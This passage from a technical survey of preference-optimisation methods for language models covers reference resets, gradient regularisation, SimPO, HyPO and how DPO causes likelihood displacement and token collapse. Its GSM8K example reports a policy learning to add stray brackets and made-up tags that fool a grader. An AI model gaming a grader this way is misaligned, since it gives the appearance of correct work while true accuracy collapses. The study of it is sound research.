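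In reinforcement learning, the reference usually moves by hard updates, called reference resets. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used them in an unusually long run of about 16,000 GPU-hours, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on automatically checked tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Training with GRPO at β = 0.0001, the team found that as the policy moved away from the reference, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. This is surprising for such a small β, but the team used the $K_3$ estimator, which can produce very large gradients for the few tokens whose probability has fallen furthest.

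NVIDIA reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When the team extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. Resetting the reference and continuing with the same setup brought further gains. Over eight runs, the model's average single-try accuracy rose by about 15% in mathematics and 14% in coding. It gained 55% on logic puzzles, partly because it learned to put answers inside the requested tags.

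These results show that a stalled run can continue, but they don't isolate the reference's contribution. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, which alone might have stabilised training. Later runs also added data, penalised answers that failed to end, doubled the samples per problem and then lengthened the context window.

Ackermann and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Reddit summaries. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the results. They then trained a smaller reward model on those labels and optimised policies against it with a variant of GRPO, either keeping the reference fixed or resetting it every 200 steps. The table gives each policy's win rate in per cent against reference summaries.

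| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 68.0 | 48.5 | 71.6 |
| Trust Region DPO | 45.5 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 73.4 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resetting the reference model raised GRPO's win rate by 8 to 16 points in three of the four cases. It made almost no difference in DPO, which is another reason to doubt that Trust Region DPO's large gains on Llama 3 carry over to every task.

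No fixed β that the team tried on Pythia 1B matched the resets at the same distance from the initial model, although in theory a weaker fixed penalty should do as well, because $n$ rounds with resets at β have the same ideal optimum as one round at β/n. The team also tried a schedule that kept the original reference and used a penalty of β/i in the i-th stretch of 200 steps. If every stretch converged, the schedule and the resets would have the same optimum at each stage. The schedule beat a constant β but fell short of the resets. The team also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed β of 0.06, around the point where the two optima should coincide. The two policies scored similarly under the small reward model, but the one trained with resets scored much higher under the gold model.

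The two policies had therefore earned similar rewards in different ways. Ackermann and colleagues trace the difference to how steep the reward is around each policy. After every reset, the size of the gradient jumped and then declined, and kept declining after the reward had levelled off. The largest loss of reward caused by small random changes to the parameters declined with it, as did the small reward model's error on the policy's own summaries. Each stretch thus ended where the reward model was more accurate, and the next one started from there.

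The ratio rule suggests that resets also help by limiting how far the policy shifts towards a newly found error, while the reference retains the improvements from earlier stretches. Suppose that in the fifth stretch the policy first comes across a type of text that the reward model overrates by 0.5. With the original reference and β = 0.06, the optimum multiplies the odds of that text by about 4,200. With a recent reference and β = 0.3, it multiplies them by only 5.3 in that stretch. The equivalence between the two settings assumes that every earlier stretch already rewarded the same text, which isn't true of a flaw that the policy discovers late.

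### Gradient regularisation in place of the penalty

If steepness is the problem, training can penalise it directly. Ackermann and colleagues drop the KL term and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\phi J \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the mean reward and φ the policy's parameters. Differentiating the second term exactly would be expensive, so they use two ordinary gradients of the loss $L$. The first, $g_1$, comes from the current parameters. The second, $g_2$, comes from the same samples after a small step ε in the direction that increases the loss. The optimiser then uses

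$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)$$

Where the surface curves sharply, $g_2$ differs a lot from $g_1$ and the correction is large. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduced to $g_2$ alone. The extra gradient raised the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

They compared the methods on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, tuning the strength of each and stopping each run early. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table shows percentage win rates against reference answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

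| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation helped most where the reward was easy to fool. In one experiment, a small language model graded answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Without regularisation, a 1.5B policy learned to add stray brackets and made-up tags that confused the grader, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it reached 55.5%, and with gradient regularisation 67.8%. When a program checked the answers instead, accuracy was 72.9% without regularisation, 72.4% with the KL penalty and 75.7% with gradient regularisation. The team didn't tune β for these mathematics runs, so the KL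 penalty might do better with tuning.

The evidence doesn't establish a general replacement for the penalty. When the team repeated the 1.5B AlpacaFarm experiment with a more accurate reward model, resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation. In separate tests on Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B scored at most 58.4% with gradient regularisation. If that figure is comparable with those in the earlier table, it is lower than the scores for both the fixed penalty and the resets. The mathematical argument linking flat optima to accurate rewards assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, but text is not continuous. The reward model can also be wrong in a flat region.

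Keeping the gradient small also doesn't protect variety. If a policy always gives the same answer, every sample earns exactly the average reward, so the policy gradient is zero. A regulariser that favours small gradients therefore doesn't penalise complete collapse, whereas a KL penalty penalises it at least somewhat.

### A stronger model, or several, as the reference

DPO doesn't require the reference to be the model that training started from. With a different reference, the ideal policy becomes that model's distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, so it reflects the reference's preferences as well as those in the data. The margins also no longer start at zero. If the reference favours the chosen response much more strongly than the initial policy does, the pair starts with a negative margin and a large weight.

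In the same study as the β sweep, Liu, Liu and Cohan found that a stronger reference model can improve DPO, but only if it resembles the model being trained. If the two behave very differently, much of the training presumably goes into imitating the reference.

To test a closely matched reference, Yuan and colleagues trained a copy of the same model with SimPO, a method that needs no reference, and used it as the reference for their own variant of DPO. Going back to the ordinary reference lowered AlpacaEval scores for two Llama 3 models by 4.1 points on average. The gain from the SimPO reference is substantial, but it requires a second preference-training run, and part of it may come from copying the SimPO model.

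A developer with several candidate references can penalise distance from all of them at once. With weights $w_i$ that sum to 1,

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \bar\pi) + \text{constant}, \qquad \bar\pi(y) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

so several reverse KL penalties are equivalent to one penalty whose reference is the weighted geometric mean of the models. This favours answers that every model tolerates over the favourites of any one of them. Suppose one reference gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, and another gives them with probabilities 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. With equal weights, the combined reference gives A and B 34% each and C 32%. C has risen from 9% because neither model rules it out. Forward KL penalties would combine the references by ordinary averaging, which would leave A and B at 45.5% each and C at 9%. Adding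 references to a reverse KL penalty is therefore an unreliable way to collect their different strengths. An answer that only one model knows can end up less likely than a mediocre one that they all know.

In a related approach, RainbowPO mixes the usual reference with an imaginary model that favours every chosen answer by the same amount. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, it beat DPO in all four settings, though by only 0.6 points in one. RainbowPO also adjusts for answer length, so these scores don't show how much the mixing contributed.

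### When the reference prefers the rejected answer

Even a good reference prefers the rejected answer in many pairs. DPO's margin is $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, where $\Delta_\theta$ is the log-odds of the chosen over the rejected answer under the policy and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity under the reference. When the reference prefers the rejected answer, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, so the margin can become large while $\Delta_\theta$ is still below zero. DPO then reduces the pair's weight although the policy still gets it wrong, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction.

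The example uses β = 1. With $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$, the margin is 2, and the logistic factor in the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. Gaps this small would hardly matter at the usual β of 0.1, but the log-probabilities of whole answers can differ by tens of nats. With $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -50$ and $\Delta_\theta = -10$, the factor at β = 0.1 is 0.018, and the policy is still 22,000 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the preferred one.

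Choosing a better reference reduces the problem only a little. A Llama 3 model already trained with SimPO still preferred the rejected answer in about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs.

A similar problem arises when the reference would almost never produce the chosen answer. Suppose the answer's probability under the reference is 10⁻³⁰ and training has raised it to 10⁻¹⁰, while the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed. At β = 0.1 the margin is 4.6 and the factor is 0.01, so learning has nearly stopped even though the policy still almost never gives the chosen answer. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) makes this argument about models that answer questions about images. Its training has several stages, and pairs in the later stages can contain such answers. Each stage therefore starts with the latest policy as the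 reference, which resets the margins to zero.

Yuan and colleagues leave the reference alone and change how the loss uses it. Their method, HyPO, replaces a negative $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})]\big)\Big]$$

If the reference ranks a pair correctly, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. If it doesn't, the loss leaves out the reference, which raises the factor from 0.018 to 0.73 in the example with $\Delta_\theta = -10$.

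In a direct comparison with DPO on Llama 3 8B, using the same settings, HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs on which the policy favoured the chosen answer from 55.9% to 60.4% and won 56% of head-to-head comparisons. The main results use a stronger recipe, which uses the SimPO-trained reference and subtracts a fixed amount from every log-odds gap. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. The team did the supervised fine-tuning for the "Base" models, and the "Instruct" models are the developers' own chat versions.

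| | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| Trust Region DPO | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| RainbowPO | 28.4 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 46.7 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

In an ablation on the Llama models, clipping alone accounts for about half of HyPO's gain over DPO, 4.7 of 8.9 points on average. Most of the rest depends on the better reference.

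The clipping gives the labels priority over the reference. If a label is wrong and the reference was right, HyPO keeps pushing the policy towards the wrong answer where DPO would have eased off, a risk that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The clipping also removes the tie to the reference on the pairs where the policy has furthest to move. That should correct the starting model's faults faster, but the win rates don't measure the effect on variety, since a judge compares only one answer per prompt from each model.

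### Training without a reference

SimPO applies to every pair what HyPO does to some. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) sets out its components, which give the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

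where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and γ here is a target margin. Two things take the reference's place. DPO subtracts a number that the reference supplies for each pair, and SimPO subtracts the same γ from all of them. Dividing by length does some of the reference's other work. A long answer has a low total probability simply because it is long, which cancels out in DPO's ratio to the reference. SimPO compares averages per token instead.

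SimPO has no reference model, so β only sets how quickly a pair loses weight as the gap between its two answers grows. Because the gaps are per token, typical values of β are much larger than in DPO, such as 2 or 10. A small gap per token can still make an enormous difference to the probability of a whole answer. If two answers have 200 tokens each, a gap of 0.5 nats per token makes one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. Only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves, which leaves SimPO vulnerable to generation collapse.

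ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[-\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)\right], \qquad p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

ORPO's first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, so it penalises any fall in their probability. In DPO and SimPO, the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. ORPO's second term, weighted by λ, favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. Because the first term ties the policy to the chosen answers in the data rather than to an earlier model, the quality of those answers matters more.

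Whether removing the reference helps depends a lot on how the compared methods are tuned. SimPO beat DPO by 3.3 to 6.4 points in all four columns of the table above. Yuan and colleagues tried two values of β for DPO. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, found a smaller advantage on IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. They used default settings for the existing methods and five random seeds each. The table below shows accuracy in per cent.

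| | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 52.6 | 51.2 | 49.5 |

ORPO made all three models worse than they were after supervised fine-tuning. Its scores also varied widely between seeds on two of them, with standard deviations of 7.5 points for Qwen3.5 and 6.2 for Ministral. Unsuitable default settings probably contributed to this as much as the method itself. In the earlier β sweep, it was DPO that did worse because of its default setting, and ORPO's apparent lead disappeared once DPO used a smaller β.

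Keeping the reference doesn't by itself stop DPO from pushing the probabilities of two answers far apart. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the log-odds between chosen and rejected answers reached 1,540 nats after 2,000 steps under DPO, but stayed near the target of 5 under IPO. These results match the theory for data without conflicting labels. In another set of runs, flipping 5% of the labels cut DPO's final log-odds from 1,041 nats to 114.

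That result suggested a way to restrain SimPO. Xu and colleagues train as if a share ε of the labels were wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(\delta) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\delta)$$

Here δ is SimPO's margin. The two terms balance at $\delta = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.9 for ε = 0.05, and beyond that point the loss reduces the margin. The smoothing raised SimPO's scores on the three models by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points, and only the 0.3-point gain was within noise. The same smoothing lowered DPO's score on every model, by 1.0 point on average.

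The limit itself probably did not produce the gains. With the team's β of 0.1, a margin of 2.9 corresponds to a gap of about 30 nats per token, far more than ordinary training is likely to reach. At smaller gaps, smoothing mainly weakens each update slightly. As ε increased from 0.01 to 0.2 in a sweep, the final gap between answers shrank steadily, but accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%.

### Other divergences

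Developers can also keep the reference and change how the penalty measures distance from it. Let $u = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and replace the reverse KL with an f-divergence, the reference's average of a convex function $f(u)$ with $f(1) = 0$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, as in the derivation of DPO, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(u) + \text{constant}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\big)\big]$$

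The constant depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair, so DPO's derivation works for a family of penalties. The generalised method, f-DPO, requires $f'$ to go to minus infinity as $u$ goes to zero. Otherwise the best policy may give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and the reward formula fails for those answers.

The reverse KL has $f(u) = u \log u$, which gives DPO. The chi-squared divergence, with $f(u) = \tfrac12(u-1)^2$, has the derivative $u - 1$. This doesn't go to minus infinity as $u$ approaches 0, so chi-squared preference optimisation adds the reverse KL and uses $u + \log u$. The linear term grows much faster than the logarithm, so it heavily penalises the policy for giving an answer far more often than the reference does. Preference data drawn from the reference contain the least information about such answers.

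The running example shows how these penalties differ. A and B each have a reward of 1, with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while C has a reward of 1.5 and a reference probability of 0.1. The table gives the total probability that the best possible policy under each penalty assigns to A and B.

| Penalty | $f'(u)$, without constants | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log u$ | 0.057 | 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
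| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | 0.176 | 0.018 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log \frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 0.006 | 1.6 × 10⁻²² |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | $u + \log u$ | 0.608 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

At β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty is by far the tightest. C rises only from 10% to 39% under it, compared with 94% under the reverse KL. At β = 0.01, even the chi-squared penalty nearly eliminates A and B, and only the forward KL keeps them at a noticeable level. The chi-squared penalty therefore guards against over-optimising uncertain rewards, but does little to preserve variety once the reward term outweighs it. When two answers have equal rewards, their odds again stay the same as in the reference, so no penalty in this family can make a rare correct answer as likely as an equally good common one.

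The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of the KL, concentrates the ideal policy even more than the reverse KL at the same β. Yet Li et al. report in *The Choice of Divergence* that it works well for preserving variety. They trained models on mathematics and on writing database queries, where reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. Both measures improved with a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty.

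The source of the samples might explain the Jensen–Shannon result, which the shape of the ideal policy can't. Li et al. compute these penalties on answers from the starting model, whereas the usual penalty in reinforcement learning is computed on the policy's own answers. An answer that the policy has stopped giving still appears among the starting model's samples, and the penalty can raise its probability again, much as ARMOR's anchors do.

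## Inspection of probabilities and internals: how text loses coherence

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can keep falling while the chosen answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The policy's probabilities still sum to 1, so other answers gain whatever probability the chosen and rejected answers lose. Displacement is benign if those other answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

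When DPO lowers the probability of the answers it trains on, the effect is often harmless. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO with its reference model, token by token. For most tokens the log-ratio between the two models lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest value in an answer was typically around −10. A single such token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely. The policy may still write something very similar with a different word there, which would explain how DPO can improve a model's text even as the training answers become less likely.

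### Why the chosen answer loses probability

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the joint fall by looking at one training step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. DPO moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so to first order

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

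where $C$ is the step size times the pair's weight. The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far a change that makes one answer more likely does the same for the other. Suppose the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 and 9. With an inner product of 2, the chosen answer gains $2C$ and the rejected one loses $7C$. With an inner product of 5, the chosen answer loses $C$ and the rejected one loses $4C$. The margin grows in both cases. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this "gradient entanglement". If the chosen answer has the longer gradient, both answers can become more likely, which is a problem when the rejected answer is a dangerous one.

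They tested the idea on GPT-2 with a sentiment task. When the answers were only "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen answer became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients of the contrasting words pointed away from each other, while those of some shared words were almost identical.

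Razin and colleagues locate the similarity inside the model instead. At each position in a text, the network's last layer produces a vector called the hidden state. The output layer holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's score, or logit, is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling them gives the probabilities. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden states over the two answers, their similarity score is

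$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

which has the same form as the expression for the chosen answer's change, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. They sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 from different points in the order. Groups with higher scores lost more probability on their chosen answers, and groups with low scores gained some. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, didn't identify the harmful pairs, so shared words are at best part of the explanation on real data.

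### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues tested how bad displacement can get by training models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. The update raises the probability of tokens whose output vectors align with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two have in common, including the negative meaning, so the tokens that gain probability can mean anything. IPO gave similar results, so a bounded target for the margin doesn't prevent displacement.

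The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of a set of unsafe prompts. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as the better one. The model was already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, and they used a reward model to choose between them. DPO on these pairs still cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training the policy to avoid the rejected refusals had also made the chosen ones less likely.

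Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a different destination. Consider a gradient step of size η that only pushes down a rejected token. It changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(\pi_i - \mathbb{1}[i = \text{rejected}]\big)$$

so every other token's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has. The table shows one such step with η = 1 on four invented tokens.

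| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| After pushing down D | 0.799 | 0.139 | 0.062 | 0.0002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.594 | 0.280 | 0.125 | 0.001 |

Lowering D's probability frees at most 0.001, yet A gains 0.1, nearly all of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect". The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely, which is common when the training pairs come from people or other models. DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, but once the two answers have diverged, that push applies to different positions in different texts.

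Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in language models by running DPO on models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and tracking the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases and unrelated sentences. Almost all of these became less likely. However, the total log-probability of the most probable next token at each position of the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. These tokens don't form an answer that the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preceding text of the chosen answer, not from its own output. But the rise shows that the predictions had become much more peaked, which Ren and Sutherland suggest leads to repeated phrases.

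One remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on the chosen answers alone. After both had four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to the other model's 69% of the time, and Claude did 60% of the time.

### A shift shared by chosen and rejected answers

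Squeezing favours tokens that were already likely, so it can't explain why some models repeat a token they almost never produced before training. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found such a case in *ECHO* (2026), when they trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to a driving situation by the severity of their physical consequences. Their loss scores a response by its average log-probability per token and has no reference model. With two responses, it is the SimPO loss without the target margin.

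After 504 steps, the model gave the best response the highest score in 99.5% of 600 lists it hadn't trained on. But 96% of the texts it generated were broken, nearly all of them repeating the fragment "textt". Li and colleagues ran the model over rejected responses and found that 89% of the probability other tokens had lost since training began had gone to this token.

When the training was repeated on 17 lineages of base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed within six times the original number of steps. Twelve of those settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash". Of the three that didn't meet the criterion for collapse, only Llama-3.2-3B trained for the full six times the original number of steps. Another, Phi-3-mini, was already repeating "speed" in 39% of its samples.

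Li and colleagues compared the final hidden states before and after training. They split the change at each position $t$ into a part common to all positions and a remainder:

$$h_t^{\text{trained}} - h_t^{\text{base}} = \bar b + r_t$$

The common part, $\bar b$, was almost the same across prompts. It was also very similar for chosen and rejected responses, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.996. The output layer takes the inner product with each token $v$'s output vector, $w_v$, so this shared shift adds a fixed amount, $w_v \cdot \bar b$, to that token's logit at every position.

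A ranking loss does little to stop such a shift, because the loss depends only on differences between scores and a shift in the hidden states changes all scores by nearly the same amount. Li and colleagues added $\bar b$ to the original model's hidden states in four cases where training had caused collapse. This lowered the scores of chosen and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the gap between them by 0.2 to 2.7 nats in an average list.

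Whether the shift ruins the text depends on how strongly it favours one token. Suppose the original model gives its top token a log-probability 20 nats higher than that of "textt", and the shift gives "textt" an advantage of 23 nats over that token. Then "textt" becomes 20 times as likely as the original top token. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the advantage to the original gap the "dose", which is 1.15 here. In 510 snapshots from their training runs, no such token was the most likely one at a majority of rejected positions while the median dose was below 1. But a dose above 1 isn't enough to ruin the text, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 and still wrote fairly fluently.

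Tokens with long output vectors gain the most from a given shift. On the driving data, these were mostly rare fragments that never occur in the training text. Such badly trained fragments make collapse easier but aren't required, since Llama-2 collapsed onto "Conf", an ordinary token, on UltraFeedback.

### Evidence that the shift causes the collapse

Four interventions support a causal role for the shift:

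- **Separating the two parts.** Adding only $\bar b$ to the original hidden states put the repeated token on top at nearly every rejected position. Adding only the remainder $r_t$ rarely did.
- **Transplanting the shift.** Adding $\bar b$ to an untrained base model made the same token dominate its text on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same length had no such effect.
- **Hiding the shift during training.** When Li and colleagues subtracted $\bar b$ from the hidden states used to score rejected responses, the main Llama-2 run no longer collapsed. The shift still grew, but it stopped pointing towards a single token.
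- **Removing the shift afterwards.** Subtracting half of its effect on the logits cut the share of broken texts on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%. Blocking only "textt" left 22% broken, because the model moved on to another rare token.

The repaired model wrote normal text but still didn't use the required answer format. It had never learned the format, and the shift had hidden this second failure.

A shared shift isn't harmful in itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the driving data also produced one, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. The shift also doesn't explain every kind of breakdown. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2 with SimPO directly from the base model, its samples degenerated into strings of unrelated words with no dominant token, and adding that run's shift to the base model didn't reproduce the damage.

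### What protects ordinary DPO

Li and colleagues then compared losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. They define a loss's "demand" as the gap per token beyond which training practically stops pushing the two answers apart, which they take to be the point where a pair's weight has fallen to about 1% of its starting value. This happens at a scaled margin of 5, so a loss that averages over tokens has a demand of $5/\beta$. DPO sums the log-ratios over the whole answer, so its demand per token is $5/(\beta|y|)$, or about 0.3 nats for a typical answer of 182 tokens at β = 0.1. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, trained in full with SimPO and through small adapters with the other losses. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's text to the base model's.

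| Loss | Training budget | Demand (nats per token) | Median dose | Broken samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, β = 0.12 | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| The same with a reference | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
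| DPO, β = 0.1 | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference to the per-token loss changed almost nothing. This fits the mathematics of the loss, though it contradicts the common belief that the reference keeps DPO's text coherent by holding the policy in place. The reference adds a fixed amount to each pair, which changes how large a gap the policy needs between the two answers' log-probabilities but does not stop both from falling together. In DPO, β protects coherence by making the loss stop pushing the answers apart early. This is consistent with the β sweep in which Tulu 2 began to produce degenerate text once β was low enough.

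Demand can't be the full explanation, though. SimPO's demand is far below 17.5 nats, the median gap that a new token has to overcome in this setting, yet models trained with it still collapsed after enough training. Li and colleagues also ran DPO with β as low as 0.0003. Their formula gives a demand of about 92 nats per token at that setting, more than twice that of the loss that led to collapse, but the dose stayed below 1. Either summing over the answer helps in some other way, or those runs ended before the policy had moved as far as the loss allowed.

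The finding also doesn't extend to RLHF, where the KL penalty applies to text that the policy itself generates. In the original models, the tokens that later dominated the output typically had log-probabilities 17 to 39 nats below that of the most likely token. Each repetition of such a token would therefore add at least 17 nats to the estimated divergence, a penalty that the DPO loss doesn't include.

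One study can establish that a reference in the loss is not enough to keep text coherent, since a single clear counterexample is sufficient. It gives weaker support for the claim that ordinary DPO is safe, because the DPO runs in the comparison all used Llama-2-7B and one dataset, and most settings had a single random seed. The per-token loss with β = 0.12 is also far more aggressive than SimPO's usual settings, and most runs started from base models, whereas developers normally start from an SFT model. When Li and colleagues trained SimPO from its developers' own SFT model, no single token came to dominate the output, even at three times the normal training budget. The text still deteriorated with longer training. A reward model scored it above the SFT model's text on 63% of prompts after the normal budget, but on only 34% after the longer one.

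### Ranking accuracy as a misleading signal

In that last comparison, the model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose from 67% to 75% while its text got worse. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues found that this accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.78 with win rate as scored by one public reward model and −0.79 as scored by another. The runs with the highest accuracy had moved the most probability away from tokens that were likely under the base model.

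These correlations don't mean that learning to rank answers makes a model write badly. The 17 runs used different losses, and much of the pattern comes from the difference between five gentle runs, including all three that used DPO, and the other twelve. The five ranked about 63% of pairs correctly and won about two thirds of comparisons. Among the twelve, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.4.

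Earlier evidence from a single training run is consistent with this. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* followed Pythia 2.8B through DPO and found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to its reference. As the model moved further away, ranking accuracy kept improving but win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling too, so a developer watching only that loss would have seen no reason to stop training.

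As in the β sweep, ranking accuracy depends only on stored answers, and *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that the model may be very unlikely to produce those answers. For example, a model that gives the better answer a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the worse one 10⁻⁵⁰ ranks them correctly but will almost certainly never write either.

The shared shift might be a more useful warning sign. In seven of nine lineages that Li and colleagues tracked closely, the token that later took over was already among the eight that the shift favoured most, up to 1,200 steps before the collapse. They found this in finished runs, so no one has yet used the signal to stop training before a collapse.

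### Remedies that anchor the chosen answer

The obvious remedy is to penalise a fall in the chosen answer's probability. DPO-Positive does this inside the DPO loss:

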